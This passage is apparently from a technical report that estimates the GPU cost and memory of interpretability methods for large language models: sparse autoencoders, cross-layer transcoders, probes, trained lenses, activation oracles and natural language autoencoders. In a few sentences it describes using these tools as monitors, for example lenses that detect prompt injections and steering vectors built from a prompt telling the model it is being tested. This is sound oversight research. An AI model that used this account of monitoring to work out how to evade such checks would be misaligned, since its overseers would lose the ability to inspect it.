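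Templeton and colleagues used a σ that replaces negative values with zero, and trained the SAE to minimize

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*w*ᵢ‖

where *w*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, so a latent stays active only where it reduces the error enough to justify the penalty. It also shrinks the values of useful latents, and researchers have to find a good λ by trial and error.

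In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided both problems with TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest latent values for each token and drops the penalty. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents. The formulas below apply to all of them, though TopK's fixed number of active latents makes some later savings easier.

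### Memory and compute

The two matrices have 2*dM* parameters, and the biases add a negligible number. Weights, gradients and optimizer state usually take 16 bytes per trained parameter, so training takes 32*dM* bytes.

The latent values also take up memory. The encoder computes all *M* of them for every token in the batch before σ sets most to zero. For 4,096 tokens and a million latents, one copy of this tensor takes 8.6 GB in BF16, and ordinary code holds several copies. The tensor's size depends on the number of tokens in the batch and the number of latents, but not on the model's width.

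The forward pass multiplies by each matrix once. The backward pass computes gradients for both matrices and for the latent values, and also for the input if the SAE subtracts a learned bias from it. Each of these six steps takes 2*dM* operations per token, so the total is 12*dM*, or 10*dM* without the input bias.

| | Llama, 131,072 latents | Llama, 1,048,576 latents | V3, 131,072 latents | V3, 1,048,576 latents |
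|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.3 billion | 34.4 billion | 1.9 billion | 15.0 billion |
| Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 69 GB | 550 GB | 30 GB | 241 GB |
| One copy of the latent tensor, BF16 | 1.1 GB | 8.6 GB | 1.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Operations per token | 26 billion | 206 billion | 11 billion | 90 billion |
| Compared with producing the activation | 3% | 25% | 15% | 122% |

The smaller Llama SAE barely fits on one H100, leaving 11 GB for the latent tensor and the input data. The larger one needs eight H100s.

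### Break-even with producing the activations

A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter, so training the SAE costs as much as producing its activations when 12*dM* = 2*A*, or

*M* = *A* / 6*d*

where *A* is the number of active parameters. This gives 4.1 million latents for Llama and 0.86 million for V3.

Below the break-even size, most of the money goes to running the large model, so it makes sense to get more use out of each activation. Training ten SAEs of 131,072 latents each on the same Llama activations costs only about a third as much as producing the activations, so it is cheap to try several sparsity levels. For V3, seven such SAEs cost more than the activations. Above the break-even size, faster SAE code saves more than faster inference.

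Reusing activations lowers the break-even point, to about 515,000 latents for Llama and 108,000 for V3 if the SAE trains on each activation eight times. Stopping the forward pass halfway through the model halves the break-even point.

Converting operations to GPU-hours requires assuming a utilization rate, the share of the GPU's nominal speed that the software achieves. An H100's nominal speed in BF16 is about 989 trillion operations per second. Meta reached 400 trillion in training, or 40% utilization. For SAEs, step times from a Goodfire study of low-precision training, covered below, imply about 230 trillion, or 23%.

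| H100-hours for 8 billion tokens | Llama, 131,072 latents | Llama, 1,048,576 latents | V3, 131,072 latents | V3, 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the activations, 40% utilization | 4,500 | 4,500 | 411 | 411 |
| Training the SAE, 40% utilization | 143 | 1,145 | 63 | 501 |
| Training the SAE, 23% utilization | 249 | 1,990 | 109 | 871 |

At 23% utilization and the median H100 price, training costs $980 and $7,800 for the two Llama SAEs, and $430 and $3,400 for V3. The 23% comes from a model with a width of 2,304 and is probably too low for these larger models. Selecting the active latents takes the same time at any width, so it should take up a smaller share of training time when the matrix multiplications are larger.

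Academic runs are usually much shorter. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on 500 million tokens from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one H200 for each. At the speeds above, the same run would cost about $145 for V3 and $1,360 for Llama 405B, of which only $60 is for the SAE.

Evaluation can take more compute than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 84 H100-hours for training 16 SAEs on language models. In one group, each 300-million-token run took roughly three hours. Evaluating the SAEs, including many intermediate versions, took 500 to 650 H100-hours. The whole project used two to three times the combined total. A budget that covers only the final training run is likely to be far too small.

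### How many latents and tokens

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4 that predicts the reconstruction error from the number of latents and *k*, the number active per token. At *k* = 64, it predicts that an eightfold increase in dictionary size, from 131,072 latents to about a million, reduces the unexplained variance only from 37% to 31%, and that no dictionary size would bring it below 19%. A larger dictionary can still add latents for rarer concepts. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

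The number of tokens is harder to choose because it depends on when the researcher stops training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests a default of 200,000 training steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations per step, for a total of 410 to 820 million. Training until the error stops falling takes many more tokens. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, SAEs with 65,536 latents needed 2.0 to 7.9 billion, depending on the learning rate. The number of tokens grew roughly as *M*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *M*^0.65 for GPT-4, where *M* is the number of latents. Extrapolating gives about 3 to 12 billion tokens for 131,072 latents and 11 to 48 billion for a million.

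These totals can include repeated activations. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggested that about 1,200 different activations per latent are enough, or 1.3 billion for a million latents. Producing 1.3 billion activations with Llama costs about $3,300, compared with $31,000 for 12 billion. Training a million latents on 12 billion tokens, including repeats, would cost about $11,700 at 23% utilization. Training the SAE would therefore cost more than producing the activations, even for Llama and with only a quarter of the break-even number of latents.

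A fixed budget can also go toward more latents or more tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that as compute increases, the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They counted only the SAE's compute, which probably understates the case for more latents when the model is dense and of Llama's size. Doubling a dictionary from 131,072 latents raises the total compute per new token by 3%, whereas doubling the number of new tokens doubles the total compute. Memory usually limits the number of latents well before compute does.

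More compute brings diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, the error approaches a floor of 0.09, and ten times as much compute removes only 18% of the error above that floor. Whether a lower error makes the dictionary more useful depends on the task. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better at isolating known concepts in single latents. In the Goodfire study, varying dictionary size by a factor of 16 and training length by a factor of 8 made no measurable difference on a set of classification tasks, though this was tested at only one layer of a small model. It therefore seems sensible to start with about 100,000 latents and increase the number only if the concepts of interest are missing.

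### Dead latents

Some latents become inactive early in training and stay inactive. They use as much memory as the others, and as much compute in dense code. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive across 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with a million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had only about 12 million working latents, which nearly tripled the memory and dense compute used per working latent.

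Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it, but only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction it writes. They also added a loss that trains a few hundred dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This loss gives the dead latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the compute. OpenAI also used it for the SAE with 2.1 million latents in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

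The percentage of dead latents is worth checking early in a long run. If half are dead after the first billion tokens, a smaller dictionary would probably have worked as well with half the memory.

### Training in lower precision

Most of the memory goes to the parameters and Adam's optimizer state, so storing these in fewer bits allows a larger dictionary on the same GPU. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) tested eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and the optimizer state. The main comparison used one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million training tokens.

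The study measured SAE quality on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, in which a probe may use only a few latents. It also measured reconstruction error on the first token of each sequence, which the SAEs were not trained on. Activations on that token are unusually large, about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen.

| Recipe | Error on first tokens in Gemma, relative to full precision |
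|---|---|
| FP8 matrix multiplications | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| BF16 weights, 32-bit optimizer state | 0.99 |
| BF16 weights and optimizer state | 1.22 |
| BF16 weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| BF16 weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 |
| BF16 weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 |
| FP8 matrix multiplications, 8-bit integer state | 30.9 |
| BF16 weights, FP8 state | 65.7 |

On the classification tasks, 8-bit optimizer state made no detectable difference. It lowered the average score on Gemma by 0.0027, while full-precision runs with different random seeds varied by 0.0056. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who ran only this benchmark would have missed the 23-fold increase in error on Gemma's large activations. For Qwen, the increase was 5.6-fold.

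Adam's running averages change slightly at each step. Ordinary rounding to 8 bits can erase each change, so the averages never move. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small changes still add up. For example, 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 the rest of the time. Stochastic rounding took no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower.

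Storing Adam's state in 8 bits also causes a problem for SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent. The updates to the thresholds were about 13 times too small, and the SAE ended up with 70 active latents per token instead of 17. Stochastic rounding did not fix this, but keeping Adam's state for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed it in a shorter run. This adds almost no memory because thresholds are a tiny fraction of the parameters.

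The study also trained a million latents on a single H100, with Gemma loaded on the same GPU. To save memory, the software computed the latents in blocks and recomputed them during the backward pass. The run lasted only 200 steps and used fewer tokens than there were latents, so it shows that training fits in memory but not how good the dictionary is. Gemma 2 2B's activations also have only 2,304 dimensions. With BF16 weights and gradients and 8-bit optimizer state, each parameter takes six bytes instead of 16, which gives the following estimates for a million latents.

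| | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,304 | 7,168 | 16,384 |
| Parameters | 4.8 billion | 15.0 billion | 34.4 billion |
| Memory for parameters at 16 bytes | 77 GB | 241 GB | 550 GB |
| Memory for parameters at 6 bytes | 29 GB | 90 GB | 206 GB |
| Latent tensors and other working memory | 20 GB | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| Total in low precision | 49 GB | 110 GB | 226 GB |
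| Most latents that fit on one H100 | 1.7 million | 760,000 | 370,000 |

A million latents would therefore fit on one H200 for V3 and two for Llama, which would otherwise need five. Recomputing the latents saves a smaller share of memory at these widths. At 524,288 latents, it cut Gemma's memory by 49% and made each step 39% slower. For Llama it would save only about 17%, because the parameters take up far more of the total.

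A full run is still impractical on fewer GPUs, even if it fits in their memory. At 23% utilization, two GPUs would take about 41 days to train a million latents on 8 billion tokens for Llama. Low precision is more useful for short experiments, or for fitting a larger dictionary on a machine the group already has. An SAE for Llama or V3 also needs its own check on unusually large activations, because the size of the effect differed greatly between two small models.

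### Sparse kernels

σ sets most latents to zero, but dense code still multiplies by all of them. A sparse kernel is GPU code that skips the zeros. If 64 of a million latents are active for a token, the kernel uses only 64 of the decoder's columns.

The encoder must compute every latent to find which are active, but the other steps involve only the active latents. Gao and colleagues therefore put the maximum reduction in compute at a factor of six, from 12*dM* to 2*dM*. With that reduction, the dictionary size at which training takes as much compute as producing the activations rises to 25 million latents for Llama and 5.2 million for V3.

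Actual gains are smaller because fetching scattered columns from memory takes time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a related sparse design that ran only about twice as fast for this reason. *CLT-Forge* switches to a sparse kernel during training once few enough latents are active. In its tests, the sparse decoder became faster than the dense one at about 20 active latents out of 16,384, and at 100 out of 65,536. Both thresholds are roughly one active latent in 700, so a TopK SAE with 64 active latents should benefit at both dictionary sizes in the tables above.

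These kernels matter most for a V3 dictionary with a million latents, where training the SAE takes more compute than producing the activations. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents trained on newly produced Llama activations, even a perfect kernel would reduce total compute by less than 3%.

### Splitting the dictionary across GPUs

When an SAE exceeds one GPU's memory, researchers split its latents across GPUs, because it has too few layers for pipeline parallelism. With eight H100s and a million latents, each GPU holds 131,072 latents with their encoder rows and decoder columns. For Llama, this takes 69 GB per GPU. Every GPU receives the same activations and computes its own latents. The GPUs then compare their largest values to choose the overall top *k*, and each GPU decodes the chosen latents it holds. An all-reduce adds the eight partial reconstructions.

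Each reconstruction of 4,096 Llama activations takes up 134 MB, which is easy to move between GPUs inside one machine. With more GPUs, each has less computation to do between exchanges, so communication is harder to overlap with computation. Gao and colleagues split their SAE with 16 million latents 512 ways and found large batches essential for efficiency. They used 131,072 tokens per batch in most experiments. In tests on GPT-2 small, batch size had little effect on the final error once they adjusted the other settings. They report that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

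Copying the whole SAE to every GPU and giving each copy different activations is simpler. This works well if the SAE fits on one GPU, but it does not reduce the memory each GPU needs.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

A dictionary trained on one version of a model can be a good starting point for another version. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind trained SAEs on the pretrained Gemma 3 models, then fine-tuned them on conversations with the chat versions. This sped up training and produced pairs of dictionaries that researchers can compare latent by latent.

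The same approach should work for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 405B, and perhaps for V3 and R1, which have the same architecture. R1's long reasoning texts differ more from ordinary pretraining text, so its dictionary may need more new latents. If fine-tuning took a tenth of the tokens, the data for a second Llama dictionary would be 800 million new activations and would cost about $2,100 instead of $20,700. The tenth is an assumption, because the Gemma Scope 2 report does not give a figure for the saving. Before committing to a longer run, a researcher can measure the old SAE's reconstruction error on a few million tokens from the new model to see how much there is to correct.

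### Dictionaries that cover several layers

An SAE describes the activations of one layer. To trace how a model computes an answer, researchers need dictionaries for many layers, and separate dictionaries often relearn the same concept at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication by letting one latent contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

Each latent then needs a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. In Llama, a latent at layer 10 needs 117 directions. With *L* layers and *m* latents in each, the number of parameters is

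*d* × *m* × (*L* + *L*(*L* + 1)/2).

The first term in the brackets counts the encoders and the second counts the decoders. The decoder term soon dominates as layers are added, so parameters and dense compute grow with the square of the number of layers, as Google DeepMind notes for Gemma Scope 2.

| With 32,768 latents per layer | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in separate transcoders for every layer | 135 billion | 29 billion |
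| Parameters in one cross-layer transcoder | 4.4 trillion | 458 billion |
| Training memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 70 TB | 7.3 TB |
| Dense compute per token, compared with the model's forward pass | 32 times | 37 times |

The Llama transcoder would have more than ten times as many parameters as Llama. Its weights, gradients and optimizer state would fill the memory of about 870 H100s. Training it densely on 3.2 billion tokens at Meta's training speed would take 58,000 H100-hours and cost $228,000. The V3 transcoder would need at least 92 H100s and cost $24,000 to train.

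Sparse kernels greatly reduce the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder, because almost all of it is in the decoders. Google DeepMind reports that with these kernels, effective compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For Llama, the encoders alone take about a sixth as much compute as the model's forward pass. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, however, so Google DeepMind split the decoder weights across many devices. Memory is therefore the main obstacle to training a cross-layer transcoder for a very large model.

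In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most useful measurements of training speed. They trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With 32,768 latents per layer, the transcoder has about 94 billion parameters, almost twelve times as many as the model. On 128 GPUs, a step of 8,192 tokens took 1.03 seconds with dense code and 0.36 seconds with their fastest sparse kernel. At those speeds, their full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 14,200 GPU-hours with dense code ($56,000 at the median H100 price) and about 4,900 with the sparse kernel ($19,000).

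Part of the gain came from reducing communication. If every GPU decodes its own latents, an all-reduce has to add the partial reconstructions for every layer, which would be 17 GB per step for 4,096 Llama tokens. Zhuo and colleagues instead divided the decoder by output entries, so that each GPU produces a finished slice of every reconstruction. The GPUs exchange only the active latents, which would be about 31 MB for the same Llama batch with ten active latents per layer.

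They also compared ways of choosing which latents stay active. Selecting the top 360 across all layers together left 27.1% of the variance unexplained and 3% of the latents dead. Selecting the top ten in each layer did almost as well, with 27.6% unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32.2% unexplained and 41% dead, even though it used more active latents. The choice between TopK and JumpReLU therefore mattered much more than whether TopK selected latents across all layers or within each one. Doubling the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11% of its value, so a group that can train only a small transcoder loses less accuracy than the difference in size suggests.

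An academic group could afford to train a dictionary on a smaller model. CLT-Forge reports training a transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, which would cost about $530. The transcoder's 20 billion parameters and 300 million training tokens imply a speed of roughly 75 trillion dense operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, the dense estimates for Llama 405B and V3 would be about five times higher.

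Initializing a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones can shorten training. Google DeepMind did this by taking latents from the earliest layer first, then adding latents from later layers unless they closely matched ones already chosen. The combined dictionary started with many active latents per token, and the number fell to the target over 50,000 steps. In one example, the directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries already contained much of what the combined one needed.

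Google DeepMind trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every size up to 27 billion, it trained dictionaries that cover four layers. Each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and the later ones among the four, so a dictionary needs four encoders and ten decoders. With 32,768 latents per layer, training such a dictionary would take 120 GB of GPU memory for Llama and 53 GB for V3, so either would fit on one H200.

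## Cheaper ways to read activations

A sparse dictionary learns its directions without labels, so training one takes a great many activations. A researcher who already knows what to look for can often find a single direction with a few thousand labeled examples, for a few dollars of GPU time even on DeepSeek V3. Other methods translate activations into words without a dictionary and cost from almost nothing to tens of thousands of dollars.

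### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one activation *x*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probe learns one weight for each entry of the activation, so it has 7,168 weights for V3 and 16,384 for Llama 405B. Training it on 10,000 examples usually takes no more than a few minutes on a CPU. Running the model and getting the labels take nearly all of the compute and labor. Labeling 10,000 examples by hand, at one minute each, takes 167 hours.

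A steering vector can be cheaper still, because the usual method involves no training:

*v* = mean of *x* with the property − mean of *x* without it

The two sets of running sums for all 61 layers of V3 take only 3.5 MB in 32-bit precision. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched control prompt.

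Finding a layer and a strength that work takes longer than computing the vector. Testing five strengths at each of ten layers, with 100 prompts per combination and 200-token answers, requires generating a million tokens. If eight H200s generate 1,400 tokens per second with V3, this takes 12 minutes and costs about $7. The assumed speed is a tenth of what Goodfire measured when a similar model processed existing text.

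### A probe study on DeepSeek V3

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labeled transcripts of 1,000 tokens each and wants to train a probe on one layer of V3. The table is based on eight H200s at the median price, processing 14,000 tokens per second, which is Goodfire's speed for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Step | Amount | H200-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the FP8 weights at 2 GB per second | 671 GB | 0.7 | $3.40 |
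| Run the model on the transcripts | 10 million tokens | 1.6 | $7.30 |
| Store one layer for a month, every token | 143 GB | | $3.30 |
| Train the probe on a CPU | 7,169 parameters | | Negligible |
| Total | | 2.3 | $14 |

Many probes use only the last token of each transcript. Those activations take 143 MB for one layer or 8.7 GB for all 61, so a researcher can save them all and compare probes at every layer without more forward passes.

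Setting up the software will probably cost more than the run. Renting the eight H200s for an eight-hour day costs $295. Generating the transcripts costs another $73 for 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, which take two hours at 1,400 tokens per second, and R1's reasoning can be much longer than 1,000 tokens. The same study with Llama 405B on existing text would take 5.6 H200-hours at Meta's training speed, which would cost $26, and 328 GB of storage.

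### The logit lens and trained lenses

The logit lens requires no training either. Multiplying one activation by the output matrix takes 2 × *d* × vocabulary size operations, or about 4.2 billion for Llama and 1.8 billion for V3. This is a small fraction of a forward pass when done for one layer, but doing it for every layer adds 65% to Llama's compute and 150% to V3's, so it makes sense to apply the lens only to the tokens of interest.

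A trained lens first passes the activation through a learned linear map. Researchers train the lens to match the model's own final prediction, so they need text but no labels. The Jacobian lens instead gets its map from averaged gradients. A *d* × *d* map has 268 million parameters at Llama's width, so one for each of the 126 layers makes 33.8 billion in total.

### OmniLens: where the memory goes

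Pettyjohn and colleagues developed OmniLens to train lenses at six sites in every layer of a model, including the attention and MLP outputs. For Llama 3.3 70B, this comes to 482 lenses with the two sites outside the layers. They divide the peak memory on each GPU into three parts:

*peak* = *base* + *optimizer* + *readout*

The base consists of the GPU's share of the frozen model, the captured activations and the GPU software's overhead. The optimizer part holds the lenses' weights, gradients and Adam's running averages, at 12 bytes per trained parameter. The figure for SAEs is 16 bytes because it includes a more precise copy of each weight. The readout part holds the vocabulary scores and the values needed to compute the loss. It took about 7 bytes per token for each vocabulary entry in measurements on GPT-2.

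Two runs on Llama 3.3 70B support this breakdown. They used the same lenses but different losses.

| GB on each GPU | Full-vocabulary loss | Reduced-vocabulary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured peak | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| Optimizer, calculated | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Readout, calculated | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Base, the remainder | 27.5 | 27.7 |

The base should not depend on the loss, and the two remainders agree to within 0.5%.

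**Low-rank translators** reduce the optimizer part. Instead of a full matrix, OmniLens learns a correction to the identity:

*L* = *I* + (α/*r*) *BA*

*A* has *r* rows of *d* entries, *B* has *d* rows of *r* entries, and α is a fixed scale. Each lens has 2*dr* + *d* parameters, including a bias, instead of *d*² + *d*. Setting *r* = 64 reduces the 482 lenses for the 70B model from 32.4 billion parameters to 509 million, and their memory from 388 GB to 6.1 GB.

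This reduction let the run fit on 40 GB A100s, because OmniLens keeps a full copy of the lenses and their optimizer state on every GPU. Splitting the full-size version across the 96 GPUs would have taken only about 4 GB on each, but required more complicated software.

How much accuracy a low-rank lens loses depends on the layer. On GPT-2 Small, its top token matched that of a full-rank lens 89% of the time at the last layer, 57% at the first layer and 70% on average. The lens also has to be trained at low rank from the start. Training at rank 64 kept the last-layer error within 7% of the full-rank lens's error, while compressing a trained full-rank lens to rank 64 raised it by 54%.

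### The reduced-vocabulary loss

The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probability *P* with the lens's probability *Q* for every token in the vocabulary. OmniLens has two versions that need fewer resources. The first, Top-*k*, compares only the model's *k* most likely tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to sum to one. This changes what the lens learns, because the loss doesn't penalize the probability the lens gives to the remaining tokens.

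The second version keeps those *k* terms and estimates the others from *n* random tokens:

*loss* = Σ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)) + (1/*n*) Σ (*P*(*t*)/*R*(*t*)) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*))

The first sum covers the top *k* tokens *v*, and the second covers the sampled tokens *t*. *R* is the probability of drawing each sampled token, and dividing by it makes the estimate correct on average. The lens still has to score the whole vocabulary to calculate *Q*, but the software can do this in chunks without keeping all the scores.

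| GPT-2 Small | Peak memory | Tokens per second | KL, last layer | KL, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 60,800 | 0.043 | 1.02 |
| Top 256 | 4.7 GB | 96,500 | 0.054 | 1.89 |
| Top 256 plus 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 50,900 | 0.067 | 1.06 |

Top-*k* is fast and uses little memory, but it nearly doubles the error in the first four layers. The sampled version avoids most of that increase and halves the memory, but it runs more slowly than the full loss.

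Scoring only selected tokens can also increase memory use, because a simple implementation copies the relevant rows of the output matrix for every position in the batch. With 8,192 positions, 512 tokens per position and a width of 4,096, those copies take 68.7 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote a GPU kernel that computes the scores without making the copies, which reduces peak memory to 0.15 GB.

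For the 70B run, the reduced loss saved less than 1 GB per GPU because each GPU processed only 2,048 tokens at a time. The reduced loss helps more with long texts. When training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a 40 GB A100, the full loss required too much memory for sequences above 2,048 tokens, while both reduced versions fit at 4,096.

### Eight steps on Llama 3.1 405B

Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, using 24 machines with four 40 GB A100s each. They trained one rank-64 lens per layer with the Top-256 loss. Together, the 126 lenses had 266 million parameters and took up about 3.2 GB with optimizer state. Each GPU processed one sequence of 256 tokens per step, and peak memory reached 37.1 GB.

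A step took about 5.5 minutes, so it used 96 × 5.5 / 60 = 8.8 A100-hours. At the median price, that is $17 per step and $137 for all eight. The loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2, but Pettyjohn and colleagues call the run "a systems demonstration only". They claim that training at this scale is feasible, not that the resulting lens is useful.

Training a usable lens this way would be expensive. Training the 70B lenses on 98 million tokens took about 1,440 A100-hours, or $2,800. At the speed of the 405B run, training on the same number of tokens would take 4,000 steps and 35,200 A100-hours, or $68,000.

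Most of that expense probably comes from how the run was set up. It processed only 74 tokens per second on 96 GPUs, because each GPU had to fetch the model's weights from the others piece by piece and then used them on just 256 tokens. If the weights stay on eight H200s, a forward pass over 98 million tokens takes 55 H200-hours at Meta's speed and costs about $250, or $2,500 at a tenth of that speed.

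The logit lens is worth trying on a task before training a lens for it. Pettyjohn and colleagues used both kinds of lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a prompt to hijack the model. They measured AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over ten tasks. The logit lens did better than the trained lens on the 8B model (0.920 against 0.893) but worse on the 70B model (0.862 against 0.889).

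The trained lens had a clearer advantage in choosing where to intervene. In a test that added a missing fact to the residual stream at high strength, intervening at the layer it indicated achieved 61% of the best possible gain on the 8B model and 82% on the 70B model. The logit lens indicated the last layer for both models, where the intervention achieved 34% and 66%.

Lens readings can still be a poor guide to where to intervene. In the 8B model, the types of site where the lenses detected the most toxic language tended to be the least effective places to reduce it, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Changing MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, even though the lenses detected the least toxicity there.

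### Training a model to describe activations

Instead of a list of likely words, a language model can give an answer in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens and adds an activation *v* at each placeholder after the copy's second layer:

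*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

*h* is the placeholder's own residual stream. The rescaling gives every added vector the same length as *h*, so one oracle can accept activations from different layers. Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. The examples included yes-or-no classification, predicting the words before or after an activation, and questions about a hidden system prompt.

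Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe activations without being asked a question. One copy of the model describes an activation in text, and a second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Before reinforcement learning, both copies train on summaries written by Claude, because some runs without this step produced garbled text that still reconstructed the activations well.

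| Method | Model | Reported compute | Cost at median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours | $39 |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours | $415 |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma 3 27B | 576 H100-hours | $2,260 |

The GPU time needed to train the two oracles grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, training one for Llama 405B would take about 520 H200-hours and cost $2,400. Only low-rank adapters are trained, so the optimizer state stays small.

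An NLA for Llama would be much harder to train. Scaling up from Gemma gives an estimate of 8,600 H100-hours, or $34,000, for the reinforcement learning alone. Training all the weights of both copies, with the second keeping two-thirds of the layers, would require 10.8 TB for the training state, enough to fill about ten machines with eight H200s each.

Using an NLA is also expensive, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript from V3 means generating five million tokens. At 1,400 tokens per second, this takes an hour on eight H200s and costs $37. A probe needs less than a second of GPU time for the same transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

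### Making descriptions cheaper and more reliable

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging neighboring activations and describing the average. Averaging in groups of 16 would cut the $37 to about $2. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, averaging helped them detect when the model had invented a result, since the evidence was spread over many tokens. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's answer.

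Shorter training may save more. Scores on all of the tests improved during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400 steps, some scores kept improving, but descriptions of the model's mathematical reasoning became less useful even as reconstruction improved. Researchers should therefore test an NLA on the intended task during training rather than rely on its reconstruction score alone.

A smaller model can also describe a larger model's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe activations from Llama 3.1 8B, with training jobs on four A100s. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses describing models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, and the models it describes include a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. If this works for Llama 405B, the large model would only have to produce the activations. That is untested, and a model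 may explain its own activations better than another model can.

Researchers can also reuse a trained NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in explained variance from applying an NLA to a lightly fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on.

Both methods produce made-up details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced these mainly through better training data, with runs of only 50 million tokens. They also suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping only answers on which at least 80% of the samples agree. On a test with secret words, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but kept only 19% of the cases and required generating ten times as much text.

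### Whether a dictionary repays its cost

At Goodfire's speed, producing 8 billion activations from one layer of V3 and training an SAE with 131,072 latents on them would cost about $6,300, as much as 450 probe studies at $14 each. Reusing 160 million activations eight times, as Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest is possible, would cut the cost to about $185, or 13 probe studies. Having a language model interpret the latents from 2,000 tokens of examples each would add 262 million tokens. At the lower price, the cost of GPU time is a weak reason not to train an SAE, so the main issue is whether it works better than the alternatives.

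Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually don't help with detecting a known property. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on different kinds of prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream remained almost perfect. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did noticeably worse on the new prompts, and training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave SAE research lower priority afterward, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

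In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They included conditions that might favor SAEs, such as very few examples or incorrect labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. For steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that SAEs were not competitive on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and that prompting the model worked best.

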